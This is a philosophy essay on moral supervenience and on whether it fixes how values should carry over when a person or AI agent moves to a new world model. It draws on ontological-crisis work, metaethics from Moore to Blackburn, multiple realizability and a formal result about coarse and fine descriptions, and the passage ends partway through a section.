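# Moral supervenience and the transfer of values between world models

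## The question and the ideas it needs

Moral supervenience is the thesis that two things cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. If one act is wrong and another is not, they must also differ in something besides wrongness, such as how much harm they did or whether the agent had made a promise. Many moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes, accept the thesis. Philosophers have mostly used it to argue about what kind of thing a moral fact could be.

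Moral supervenience may also bear on a more practical problem. People sometimes replace their picture of the world with a better one, and machines may do the same. The things they valued in the old picture may not appear in the new one. If the nonmoral facts about a situation fix its moral value, it seems there should be a correct way to carry values over from one picture to the next. How much supervenience can help us find it depends on how the thesis is stated and on what it takes to translate a value. An example from physics makes the problem of translation easier to see.

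### A goal stated in terms of temperature

Suppose a caretaker wants a room to be at 20 °C and thinks of temperature as a simple property of air that a thermometer measures. The caretaker then learns some physics that describes the room as roughly 10²⁷ molecules, each with a position and a velocity. This description doesn't list temperature as a property of anything. What happens to the caretaker's goal?

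For an ordinary gas there is a good answer, and metrologists have built it into the definition of the kelvin. The old definition relied on a property of water. LNE, a French metrology laboratory, explains that the new one rests on the thermal motion of the atoms in any body. In *SI unit*, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) sets the Boltzmann constant *k* at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so a rise of one kelvin increases the thermal energy *kT* by that many joules. In a gas, the average energy of a molecule's movement through space is (3/2)*kT*, or about 6.07 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 20 °C. Individual molecules move at different speeds, and NIST, the American standards institute, notes that temperature applies to the average over the collection. So the caretaker can take any arrangement of molecules, average their energies, divide by (3/2)*k* to get a temperature,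 and value the arrangement as before.

A *world model* (much of the literature calls it an ontology) is the set of things, properties and states someone uses to describe the world. A *value function* gives each state in a world model a value. A *translation map* matches the states of one world model to those of another. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, combines these. The agent has a value function on its old model $O_0$, $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$, and needs a map from its new model $O_1$ to the old one, $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$. The composite $U \circ \phi$ is then a value function on the new model, because $\phi$ maps each new state to an old one and $U$ gives the value of that old state. The map runs from new to old because the old states are the ones that already have values.

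In the caretaker's case, $\phi$ is the averaging rule. It maps a vast number of molecular arrangements to the same temperature, so the molecular description is *fine* and the thermometer's is *coarse*, meaning that the first distinguishes states that the second lumps together. The same property, such as being at 20 °C, can be present in virtue of many different arrangements. Philosophers call this *multiple realizability*, and each arrangement is a *realiser* of the property.

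It is not always obvious what $\phi$ should be. De Blanc's own example is an agent that works out temperature from the movement of atoms and then receives a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this predicament an "ontological crisis". Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagined a robot that collects loose change around a house. When a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, the robot crashes because its value function requires a list of household objects as input and gets particles. Wei Dai's more serious case is pain. In the everyday model, pain is a quantity attached to a person. Physics has no such quantity, and nobody can yet specify which patterns of particles amount to pain.

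Even clear physics may not settle what people should value. Arbital was an online reference work with many pages on AI alignment. Its page *Rescuing the utility function* asks the reader to imagine people who value warmth for its own sake, as a feature of the world and not just as a feeling. They discover that heat is disordered kinetic energy. They might go on valuing warmth under this new description, or they might conclude that real warmth never existed and stop caring. Arbital recommends the first response as a default. But both leave a person with consistent values, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The problem is harder if these people had counted the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same valued warmth. Physics and chemistry will distinguish the two, but measurement cannot settle whether both should keep their value.

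### Moral realism and its two branches

Someone who stops caring about warmth may only have changed their tastes. A moral realist thinks morality is different, because people can be wrong about it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of those claims are true. Non-cognitivists reject the first commitment because they take moral claims to express attitudes. Error theorists accept the first but reject the second because they think there are no moral facts to report. Many realists add that moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes towards them, and "moral realism" from here on includes that addition. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls realism without the addition "minimal" and realism with it "robust". The addition matters for translation because, if moral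 facts depended on the attitudes of whoever was doing the valuing, a new world model that upset those attitudes could change the facts too. Mental states can still count morally on the robust view. For example, whether an act hurt someone depends on the victim's mind, but thinking the hurt unimportant does not make it so.

Realists disagree about what moral facts are. *Naturalists* hold that they are natural facts, usually meaning the kind that scientific methods can tell us about, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) says that philosophers agree on very little about what "natural" means. A common model is the identity of water and H₂O, which nobody could have discovered just by thinking about the words. Goodness might likewise turn out to be pleasure, or the satisfaction of certain desires. If so, carrying moral values into a new model would resemble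 the caretaker's problem. An agent would find the identity, then track the property under its new name. But some naturalists offer no such identity. They hold that goodness is itself a natural property and that no other term refers to it. This position is coherent, but it would be of little use to an agent that has a new physics and doesn't know how to locate goodness in it.

*Non-naturalists* hold that moral properties exist and are neither identical with natural properties nor reducible to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* takes the account of goodness in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) as the standard example. A non-naturalist can agree that every pleasant thing is necessarily good and still deny that being good is the same as being pleasant. On this view, even a complete natural description of the world leaves out goodness. Something must connect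 the things described to their moral properties, and supervenience looks like a candidate.

### What supervenience claims

Supervenience applies well beyond ethics. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B when "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) puts it. The entry gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last microphysical detail. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so those supervene on the microphysical properties of the canvas. The copy could still sell for a different price at auction, because price depends on who painted it, which is not a fact about the canvas alone.

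The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces moral supervenience with the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it were just like this one in every other respect, including how much the manager took and how, the trust the customers had placed in the manager, what the money was spent on, and all the consequences. The same goes for other examples, from genocide to insulting a neighbour's hat, and a general thesis explains this pattern better than a long list of separate necessities. The entry also draws on Henry Sidgwick's point that we accept brute accidents in the physical world, but do not accept that an act might just happen to be wrong while another act exactly like it just happens to be fine. The philosopher Gideon Rosen has called supervenience "the least controversial thesis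 in metaethics", metaethics being the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

The properties that the manager's twin must share are the *base properties*. Philosophers disagree about whether to characterise them as natural, non-moral, descriptive or something else, so "base" is a placeholder for whichever characterisation is right.

The slogan covers several theses of different strength. *Weak* supervenience compares things within a single possible world, that is, within one complete way things might have been: no two acts in the same world can share all their base properties and differ morally. This leaves room for a "utilitarian" world, where the right acts are always those that maximise happiness, and a separate "Kantian" world, where the right acts are always those that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative. *Strong* supervenience excludes that combination,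 because it compares acts across worlds as well as within them. In symbols, with A for the moral properties and B for the base properties, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience* gives it as

$$\Box\,\forall x\,\forall F \in A\,\big[Fx \rightarrow \exists G \in B\,\big(Gx \wedge \Box\,\forall y\,(Gy \rightarrow Fy)\big)\big]$$

The box means "necessarily". If *x* is the embezzlement and *F* is wrongness, then *x* has some base property *G*, and anything that has *G* in any possible world is wrong. Without the second box, the formula expresses the weak thesis. *G* will rarely be simple. Taking money from a client is not always wrong, since the client may have asked for it, so *G* has to combine everything that matters about the case, including what was absent from it. The formula therefore requires the base to contain such compound properties, and it puts no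 limit on their length.

*Global* supervenience compares whole worlds. Any two worlds with the same pattern of base properties have the same pattern of moral properties. This form suits properties that depend on a thing's surroundings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a dollar bill, which is a dollar only because of who printed it and where, so even an excellent counterfeit is not a dollar. Strong supervenience entails both of the other forms. Philosophers disagree about whether global supervenience entails the strong form, but according to *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong*, all three are equivalent for a large class of properties.

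Supervenience claims also differ in how strong the "cannot" is. Electrical and thermal conductivity vary together in metals because of a law of nature, and with different laws they might not. A gold atom, by contrast, has 79 protons in every way the world could have been, which philosophers call *metaphysical necessity*. Most defenders of moral supervenience want a "cannot" at least that strong. An agent revising its physics has reason to want this too, because a link between facts and values that held only because of certain natural laws might fail when the agent learned that the actual laws were different.

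Supervenience is reflexive, since any set of properties supervenes on itself. It is also transitive. If moral properties supervene on psychological and social ones, and those supervene on physical ones, then moral properties supervene on physical ones. This conclusion is only as strong as the weaker of the two claims behind it, and some philosophers think that a physical duplicate of a conscious person could lack experience altogether. If they are right, the link between the psychological and the physical holds only by natural law, and a purely physical model of the world might omit something of great moral importance. Supervenience also doesn't have to run both ways, since two embezzlements can be equally wrong but involve different banknotes.

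Supervenience is a pattern of covariation, and it does not explain why the pattern holds. Such patterns can hold even when neither thing makes the other so. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today, because the arithmetic cannot vary at all and so cannot vary without the T-shirt varying. R. M. Hare applied the word "supervenience" to morality in a 1952 book, though by his own account the word was already in use at Oxford in the 1940s. Simon Blackburn later argued against realism on the grounds that the explanation is missing.

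### Why a realist might see a bridge

Realism and strong supervenience together yield an attractive argument. Every situation has some moral standing, whatever anyone thinks of it, and its base properties fix that standing. When an agent moves from one world model to another, it changes how it describes the base properties, but not the properties themselves. So the situation's moral standing doesn't change either, and the correct value function on the new model gives each state the value its situation had all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the underlying thought with an image from Saul Kripke, in which God has nothing left to do once she has fixed the base properties.

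The argument works only if the new model is detailed enough to record whatever matters morally. If a single state covered both a gift and a theft, no one value would be correct for it. The argument also covers less than the caretaker might hope, since a preference for 20 °C over 18 °C is hardly a moral matter.

The argument also makes no use of the old value function. The realist goes directly from base properties to values, whereas de Blanc's composite $U \circ \phi$ starts from what the agent already values and maps it onto the new model. If the agent's old values were mistaken, the realist's route would correct them, while de Blanc's would preserve the mistake. Below, a *mapping* is any rule that assigns values to the states of a new world model, by either route. Three questions about mappings need separate answers.

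Strong supervenience comes closest to guaranteeing that a mapping from base properties to moral properties exists. If things with the same base properties always have the same moral properties, even across possible worlds, then some rule leads from base properties to moral ones. Weak supervenience would allow a different rule in each possible world.

Strong supervenience does not determine the mapping's content. A rule on which rightness follows happiness in every possible world satisfies it, and so does a rule on which rightness follows the categorical imperative in every possible world. Even a rule that nobody has ever found plausible would satisfy it, provided the rule treated like cases alike. Realists believe that one such rule is true and the rest are false. That belief comes from their realism or from some particular moral theory, since the covariation would hold whichever rule were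 true.

A mapping might exist, with its content fully settled, even though no agent that needed it could find it. One careful version of the supervenience thesis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this. On that version, it is part of the concept of wrongness that every wrong act has some base property that necessarily goes with being wrong, but "we may not know which".

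## How supervenience entered ethics, 1903–1985

Philosophers relied on something like moral supervenience before anyone used it to argue about moral facts. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, used it as a check on self-deception. In *Methods of Ethics*, he pointed out that physical explanations always leave something arbitrary. If we ask why one region of space contains more matter than the region beside it, we can only describe an earlier arrangement of matter, which needs explaining just as much. We do not accept such arbitrariness in ethics. If an act is right for A and wrong for B, there must be something in their natures or circumstances that we can regard as "a reasonable ground for difference in their duties".

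To apply the check, someone who badly wants to break a promise asks whether any similar person in similar circumstances ought to break it too. Often the answer is plainly no, and the act stops looking right. But Sidgwick did not think that passing the check made an act right, and thought Kant had expected too much of it. Nearly all conscientious people could sincerely want everyone to follow the principles they act on, so if passing were enough, they would all be right even when they disagreed about what to do in a particular case.

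Sidgwick's rule is in one respect stronger than supervenience. Any two embezzlers differ in something, even if only in shoe size, and bare supervenience allows that difference to be what makes them differ morally. Sidgwick's rule forbids this unless someone can show why shoe size is a reasonable ground for a difference in duty.

### Moore on intrinsic value

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that no natural description means the same as "good". For example, a person can agree that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good, which would be a silly question if the two words meant the same thing. This *open question argument* led Moore to treat goodness as something beyond the natural facts, so he had to work out how it was related to them.

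In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) asked what people want when they insist that value is objective. Suppose "better" just meant "more favoured by evolution". Value would then be fully objective, but people who believe in objective value would still reject the definition. In a different environment, or under different laws of nature, evolution might favour a different type of human being, and the better type would become the worse one without changing at all. Moore concluded that these people want value to be *intrinsic*, meaning that whether a thing has it, and to what degree, depends solely on what the thing itself is like. It follows that anything exactly like a good thing must be good to the same degree. Moore thought beauty was intrinsic too, so a perfect copy of an El Greco would have to be as beautiful as the original.

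Moore spent several pages on what "must" means in the claim that exact duplicates must have the same value, but never fully explained it. It could not mean only that duplicates never in fact differ in value, because that would be true if everything valuable happened to be unique. Moore did not mean a causal "must" either. Causal laws might guarantee that every duplicate of a beautiful thing arouses the same feeling in everyone who sees it, but Moore wanted a link that would hold even if the laws changed. Moore compared this link to colour, since an exact duplicate of a yellow patch would be yellow in any universe, but could not derive even that from a law of logic. Moore wrote "I must confess I don't know" about what this unconditional "must" means. Philosophers today would probably call it metaphysical necessity, but that term does not explain it.

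Moore also thought that value differed from yellowness, though he found the difference hard to state. He thought a list of all of a thing's intrinsic properties would describe it completely without saying that it was good. Only a necessity he could not explain would connect the description to the value.

### Hare on the word "good"

R. M. Hare moved the discussion from things to the words we use to evaluate them. He held in 1952 that if St Francis was a good man, then nobody can be exactly like Francis in every other respect and not be a good man, and that anyone who disagrees has misunderstood the word "good". *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* (Franzén 2024) quotes a longer example from Hare's 1952 book, in which two pictures hang side by side and one is a replica of the other. We can say that the pictures are exactly alike except that one is signed, but we can't say that they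 are exactly alike except that one is good, because a listener will ask what makes it good, and there has to be an answer.

Franzén argues that the meaning of "signed" already connects it to other differences, such as extra paint in one corner, whereas the meaning of "good" does not connect it to any. This is a reply to the objection that a signature also requires some other difference. Hare accepted Moore's open question argument and concluded that the meaning of "good" does not make any list of characteristics entail goodness. A competent speaker therefore knows that something must make one picture better than another, but may be unable to say what.

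Hare (1952), a non-cognitivist, explained why a language would contain a word like "good" by its use in teaching. *The Language of Morals* compares moral education with driving lessons. A learner is taught to change gear when the engine makes a certain noise, not just to change gear *now*. An instructor who could only say "now" would have to sit beside the pupil on every drive. Parents cannot make their children's future decisions either, so they have to teach principles, which apply to kinds of situation. If people use "good" to pass on standards, then calling one man good and his exact double not good would leave a learner with no standard to learn.

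This doesn't fully explain supervenience. Critics including Nick Zangwill and Nicholas Sturgeon, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, reply that a practice can be useful without being a conceptual truth. Teaching also requires consistency only across situations fairly like the ones people actually meet, whereas moral supervenience is a claim about every possible world. A driving instructor, for example, doesn't need rules that would still hold if petrol didn't burn.

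### Consistency without moral facts

Hare's explanation is about how people should use moral words, and it would work equally well if there were no such property as goodness. In 1988 James Klagge distinguished supervenience claims about properties from those about judgements. *Ontological* supervenience means that things with the same base properties have the same moral properties. *Ascriptive* supervenience means that anyone who believes two situations are alike in all base respects, but still treats them as morally different, makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible mistakes. The person might hold a false or unjustified belief, misuse moral words, or make a moral mistake, as when a judge sentences identical offenders differently on a whim.

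A non-cognitivist can accept the claim about judgements without accepting moral facts, by treating the mistake of judging exact duplicates differently as a misuse of words. A realist can accept it too, because if moral properties supervene on base properties, different verdicts on exact duplicates can't both be true. But inferring the claim about properties from the claim about judgements requires realism as a further premise.

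The claim about judgements requires someone with a new world model to be consistent by giving the same value to any two states they believe are alike in base respects. Like the people who valued warmth, they could meet this requirement with quite different values.

### Blackburn's ban on mixed worlds

Simon Blackburn thought that this consistency was easy for a non-cognitivist to explain and very hard for a realist. He published the argument in 1971 and returned to it in 1984 and 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the 1984 version. In outline, with N standing for a complete natural description of an act, it goes like this:

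1. It is a conceptual truth that two acts with the same natural properties have the same moral properties.
2. No natural description conceptually entails a moral one. A Kantian who denies that maximising happiness makes an act right may be mistaken, but does not misunderstand the word "right".
3. By 2, our concepts allow for an act that is N and wrong, and they also allow for an act that is N and not wrong.
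4. By 1, our concepts do not allow for a world that contains both.

Blackburn asked realists to explain why there can't be a *mixed* world, in which some N acts are wrong and others are not. If wrongness is a property, and the meaning of "wrong" doesn't connect it to N, we would expect such a world to be possible. Blackburn compares the absence of mixed worlds to a situation with two groups of people where "there is a ban on them travelling to the same place" (quoted in Noonan 2020, *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism*). His own explanation was that moral attitudes serve to guide decisions, and could not do so if they distinguished between situations that were exactly alike. The objection to Hare applies here as well, because people can make decisions perfectly well without being consistent across every possible world.

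### Replies from realists

Many critics replied that Blackburn had misdescribed what needs explaining. James Dreier returned to the example of St Francis. We know that nobody is exactly like Francis and yet not good, but we also seem to know that nobody *could have been*. If that is right, then if an N act is wrong in any possible world, N acts are wrong in all of them. Only one of Blackburn's two kinds of act is possible, so there is no puzzle about why the two never occur in the same world. Franzén suggests that Hare and Blackburn missed this because they shared the old empiricist assumption that all necessity comes from concepts. A standard counterexample is that gold necessarily has 79 protons, which nobody could have discovered by reflecting on the concept of gold.

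Noonan thinks this reply works only against Blackburn's later formulation. In 1971 Blackburn argued from what people can know *a priori*, that is, without investigating the world, and did not mention possible worlds. Speakers can know a priori that natural duplicates are moral duplicates, but for any natural description, they cannot know a priori that acts fitting it are wrong. Realists still have to explain that combination, whatever they think about other possible worlds.

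Dreier did have an explanation, at least for naturalists. Perhaps it is part of the meaning of "good" that it names a natural property, as it is part of the meaning of "water" that it names a physical kind. Someone who thinks two liquids could be physically identical when only one is water doesn't understand the word. But people understood "water" long before they knew about H₂O. In the same way, speakers could know that natural duplicates must be equally good without knowing which natural property goodness is.

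An example that Noonan takes from the philosopher Gareth Evans shows how this is possible. In the example, "Julius" names whoever invented the zip. The inventor was Whitcomb L. Judson, but someone can understand the name without knowing that. If this person has complete lists of Ann's and Bob's acquaintances, all under their ordinary names, and the lists are identical, they can tell without any research that either Ann and Bob both know Julius or neither does. But they can't tell from the lists whether Ann knows Julius, even if "Whitcomb L. Judson" is on both. We get Blackburn's combination if we replace the lists with natural descriptions and "knows Julius" with "is wrong", yet nobody finds the combination mysterious in the case of Julius.

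Russ Shafer-Landau replied in 2003 that our concepts give us only limited insight into reality, so we shouldn't be surprised if they reveal the general link between natural and moral properties but none of the specific ones. This reply doesn't require goodness to be a natural property, but it explains less, because it accounts for our ignorance of the specific links and not for our knowledge that there are any. Non-naturalists can't use Dreier's explanation, and philosophers now direct the challenge mainly at them.

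Dreier's explanation also leaves out a good part of what Hare noticed. Hare's examples included pictures and rooms, and Franzén doubts that even committed moral realists would want "nice room" to work like a term for a natural kind. Franzén prefers to explain the whole pattern by attitudes. When people like a wine, they like its flavour, so they automatically like the flavour of any other wine that tastes exactly the same. When they consider other possible worlds, they judge them by the attitudes they actually have. Blackburn answered the suggestion that kicking dogs would be fine if nobody disapproved of it in this way. We reject the suggestion because we now disapprove of kicking dogs even in that imagined world. An exact double of St Francis therefore gets the same verdict in every possible world. If Franzén is right, even strong supervenience is no evidence for realism, because attitudes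 would produce the same pattern.

### Knowing that some description suffices

Most replies to Blackburn do not dispute his first two premises. Given those premises and strong supervenience, competent speakers can know that some natural description is sufficient for wrongness without knowing which one.

Suppose someone has a complete physical description of an act. Understanding the word "wrong" is enough for them to know that any other act with that description has the same moral status, but not to know what that status is. They could identify Julius, because the name comes with the clue that Julius invented the zip, and patent records lead to Judson. Dreier's account of "good" provides a much less informative clue, because knowing that goodness is a natural property is like knowing only that Julius is a person.

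Human reactions might supply a better one. Noonan supposes, purely as a hypothesis, that "heat" names whatever physical property causes a certain sensation in us. Investigators could look for the cause and find molecular motion, which would still be heat if people stopped being able to feel it. Yablo and Dohrn have applied the same idea to moral terms. Someone with a new physics would then look for whatever property prompts our moral reactions, and might find it if those reactions all had a common cause. But this depends on a particular theory of what moral words mean, which supervenience does not imply.

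The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supervenience is compatible with a rule on which everyone ought always to do what I want. Suppose the speaker is Ann, so that acts are wrong exactly when they go against her wishes. Ann's wishes are psychological facts, so they belong among the base properties. Two acts with the same base properties must therefore either both go against her wishes or both comply with them, and the rule gives them the same verdict in every possible world. Utilitarianism satisfies supervenience for the same reason, with happiness in place of Ann's wishes. More generally, if the base properties sort acts into $k$ kinds, there are $2^k$ ways to label the kinds right or wrong (1,024 for ten kinds), and supervenience excludes none of them.

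Hare tried to exclude rules like Ann's by barring proper names from the base. Ann could avoid this restriction by replacing her name with a description so detailed that nobody else happens to fit it. Sidgwick's demand for a reasonable ground is harder to evade, since few people would accept one person's wishes as a reasonable ground for everybody's duties. But rejecting that ground is already a moral judgement about which differences matter, and choosing among the remaining rules would take many more such judgements.

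## What a coarse description settles about a finer one, from 1967

Suppose an agent has correctly labelled ten kinds of act as right or wrong, and then adopts a better description of the world that splits each kind in two. There are now 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to label the twenty new kinds. The agent could settle every label by giving each new kind the label of the old kind it came from, but this works only if none of the new distinctions matters morally. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this problem comes from philosophers of mind, who began to ask in the late 1960s how one mental state relates to the many physical arrangements that can underlie it.

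### One property, many arrangements

When *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975) was first published in 1967, some philosophers thought that pain would turn out to be a brain state, much as water turned out to be H₂O. Putnam argued that they would need to find a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could ever be in. Any extraterrestrial that could feel pain would have to share it too. Putnam admitted that this was possible, since evolution has produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals out of different kinds of cells. But the theory was meant to cover every mental state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had different physical bases in mammals and octopuses. A defender could define "state A or state B" as a single physical state, but Putnam thought this too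 ad hoc to take seriously.

Putnam proposed that pain is a *functional* state, which means that what makes it pain is how it relates to an animal's sensory inputs, its behaviour and its other states. Many ordinary kinds are functional. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, gives the example of a carburettor, which is anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine, whatever it is made of. For a more exact example, Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, describes a machine that sells drinks for ten cents. It has two internal states, S1 and S2, and a table gives everything it does:

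| Coin | In S1 | In S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five cents | No output; go to S2 | A drink; go to S1 |
| Ten cents | A drink; stay in S1 | A drink and five cents change; go to S1 |

In effect, a machine in S1 has no credit and a machine in S2 has five cents of credit. S2 might be the position of a lever in one machine and a voltage in another. Block's point is that it is hard to think of a physical property that all possible machines in S2 share and that nothing else has. A difference in materials alone wouldn't show this, because things made of different materials, such as wood and metal, can still share a physical quantity such as temperature.

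Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to economics. People have paid each other with wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description that covered every monetary exchange would be "wildly disjunctive", a long series of alternatives joined by "or". A law of economics would also have to cover forms of money that nobody has invented yet, so even a complete list of past payments would not be enough.

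None of this conflicts with supervenience. Davidson argued in *Mental Events* that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones, yet he accepted that two events alike in all physical respects cannot differ mentally. He used ethics to argue that supervenience does not imply reducibility. If it did, moral properties would reduce to descriptive ones, and he thought there was good reason to believe that they do not. He allowed that a physical predicate might cover exactly the events of a given mental kind, but constructing it might require "a lengthy and uninstructive alternation".

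Wrongness seems at least as varied as money. Embezzlement, torture and breaking a promise can all be wrong, but they have little else in common. Each can also be realised in many ways, since a person can break a promise by speaking, keeping silent or missing a train. A physical description of wrongness would have to cover the variety both between kinds of wrong act and within each kind.

Multiple realisation in actual brains may be less common than philosophers once assumed. In one experiment, researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could apparently still see. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, reports the sceptics' reply that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. So it is unclear whether they had the same capacity as normal ferrets, and whether what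 realised it was really different. This dispute doesn't affect the moral case, because nobody doubts that there are many physical ways to break a promise.

### From supervenience to a function

In 1984 Jaegwon Kim showed how to derive a rule that covers every possible case from strong supervenience. *Supervenience arguments under relaxed assumptions* (Schmitt and Schroeder 2009) sets out the derivation. Here is a version for wrongness in which the only base properties are whether an act harms someone and whether that person consented.

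1. Combine the base properties and their negations in every possible way. This gives four complete descriptions, such as "harmful and without consent". (With *n* such properties there are at most 2ⁿ.) Two acts that fit the same complete description have all the same base properties.
2. Pick out each description that a wrong act could fit. Suppose "harmful and without consent" is one of them, so that in some possible world an act of that description is wrong. By strong supervenience, every act of that description is wrong in every possible world, because it has the same base properties as the first act. So the description is sufficient for wrongness.
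3. Join the chosen descriptions with "or". Every possible act fits one complete description, so an act is wrong exactly when it fits one of those on the list.

An agent could repeat this for each degree of moral value. The result is a function from complete base descriptions to moral values. The function is normally many-to-one, since very different acts can be equally wrong. The derivation proves that the list exists but doesn't show what is on it, because sorting the descriptions in step 2 requires moral knowledge.

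The list may also be infinite. In *Supervenience and Infinitary Logic*, Glanzberg (2018) reports that this alone has troubled some philosophers, while logicians have studied infinitely long formulas in depth. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, Butterfield (2011) treats supervenience as a weaker relative of reduction that permits infinitely long definitions, and he denies that multiple realizability is an obstacle to reduction. Philosophers also dispute whether joining properties with "or" produces a genuine property, and Frank Jackson later based an argument about rightness on the claim that it does. The function exists either way, because it needs only one value for each description.

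A function can exist, so that the base fixes the answer, even when the vocabulary of the base cannot express that function. Davidson's example is truth in a formal language that can express some arithmetic and describe its own grammar. Two sentences made of the same symbols in the same order are either both true or both false, so the symbols and their order fix the truth value. Yet Alfred Tarski proved that if such a language is consistent, no predicate in it applies to all and only its true sentences. Davidson warned against taking the analogy with the mind too far, and he offered no comparable proof about mental or moral terms.

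Kim's second step also assumes that the two possible worlds whose acts it compares are possible relative to each other, not merely relative to ours. Ralph Wedgwood rejects the logic that guarantees this. As Schmitt and Schroeder explain, he can then accept a form of strong supervenience and still allow acts with the same complete description to be wrong in one possible world and not in another. An agent unsure which world it was in would have no single rule to rely on. Most discussions assume the standard logic, on which Kim's step is valid.

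### When the coarse description is enough

Kim's function takes complete descriptions, but no agent has ever had one, since actual world models leave things out. An agent therefore needs to know when it can determine moral values from an incomplete description, and whether those values still hold under a fuller one.

Let $F$ be the set of fine states and $C$ the set of coarse states. A map $p: F \to C$ sends each fine state to the coarse state that includes it, as the caretaker's averaging rule sends an arrangement of molecules to a temperature. The fine states that $p$ sends to the same coarse state form a *cell*.

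If morality supervenes on the coarse description, it also supervenes on the fine one. Take any two situations in the same fine state. Since $p$ sends that fine state to only one coarse state, the two situations are also in the same coarse state, and therefore have the same moral value. So there is a function $M$ that gives the moral value of every fine state.

Now suppose only that morality supervenes on the fine description, so that $M$ exists. When does morality supervene on the coarse description too? Fan (2016), in *A Modal Logic of Supervenience*, treats supervenience as a matter of agreement, so here agreement about the coarse state has to imply agreement about moral value:

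$$p(f_1) = p(f_2) \;\Rightarrow\; M(f_1) = M(f_2) \quad \text{for all } f_1, f_2 \in F.$$

In other words, $M$ is constant within each cell. This holds exactly when $M = V \circ p$ for some value function $V$ on the coarse states.

To prove one direction, suppose $M$ is constant within each cell. Let $V(c)$ be the value that $M$ gives to every fine state in the cell of $c$, or any value if the cell is empty. Then $V(p(f)) = M(f)$ for every fine state $f$. Conversely, suppose $M = V \circ p$ and $p(f_1) = p(f_2)$. Then $M(f_1) = V(p(f_1)) = V(p(f_2)) = M(f_2)$, so $M$ is constant within each cell.

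The condition fails for a coarse state that covers both a gift and a theft. Morality can then supervene on the fine description but not on the coarse one.

The composite $V \circ p$ is the same construction as de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$, so by this result his method and the realist's agree when the old values were correct and no distinction within a cell matters morally. For the caretaker this is automatic, because a person who cares only about temperature has already decided not to care which arrangement of molecules produces it. A moral realist can't settle the matter by deciding, because on the realist's view $M$ does not depend on what anyone cares about.

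For the agent with ten kinds of act that each split in two, only 1,024 of the 1,048,576 labellings give both halves of every pair the same label. If the agent knew that the correct labelling was one of those, its old labels would determine all the new ones. But it would then have to know that none of the ten new distinctions matters morally. Supervenience on the fine description doesn't establish this, because all 1,048,576 labellings satisfy it.

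### A patient under anaesthetic

A hospital might use a single state in its records, *unresponsive under anaesthetic*, for patients who neither move nor speak during surgery. Its doctors might then learn that the state covers two conditions. Most of the patients are unconscious, but a few are still aware and paralysed by a muscle relaxant, so they feel the operation but can't signal that they do.

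Let the operation be worth 100 if the patient is unconscious and −900 if the patient is aware, and let one patient in 1,000 be aware. (All these numbers are invented.) The average value of an operation is then

$$0.999 \times 100 + 0.001 \times (-900) = 99.$$

Suppose the hospital had always used the value 99. That is exactly the average, and it is still the right number for a surgeon who must decide whether to operate and cannot tell the patients apart. But it is wrong for every patient, since it is 1 too low for each of the 999 who are unconscious and 999 too high for the one who is aware.

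The average also depends on how many patients are aware. If the fraction is $q$, the average is $100 - 1000q$. It falls to 90 if one patient in 100 is aware, and to zero if one in 10 is. Using different drugs could therefore change the value of "unresponsive under anaesthetic" without changing the value of either condition. The figure of 99 for the coarse state was specific to that hospital and the drugs it was using at the time.

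The hospital also cannot recover the two fine values from the average. If $x$ is the value for unconscious patients and $y$ the value for aware ones, it knows only that $0.999x + 0.001y = 99$. The correct pair, 100 and −900, satisfies this equation, but so do 99 and 99, which ignores the discovery, and 98 and 1,098, which would make being awake during surgery much better than being unconscious. Supervenience on the fine description is consistent with all three pairs.

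Nobody would take the last pair seriously. Surgeons operated on conscious people before there were anaesthetics, and everyone knew it was terrible. The hospital's old model presumably had a state for such patients, with a very low value, and a paralysed patient who can feel the knife is like them in the way that matters. So the doctors can take a value for the new state from elsewhere in their old value function. To do this they have to judge that suffering matters here and the ability to scream does not. The judgement is easy, but it is a moral one, and they can't derive it from $p$ or the figure of 99.

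### Arrangements nobody has met before

The doctors had a comparable case to draw on. But sometimes a new model or invention introduces a realiser that nobody has seen before, and people disagree about which old cases it resembles.

Under one rule, pain is bad wherever something has the functional organisation of a creature in pain. Under another, it is bad only where nervous tissue realises that organisation. If every creature so far with that organisation has also had nervous tissue, the two rules agree about every past case. Both also satisfy strong supervenience.

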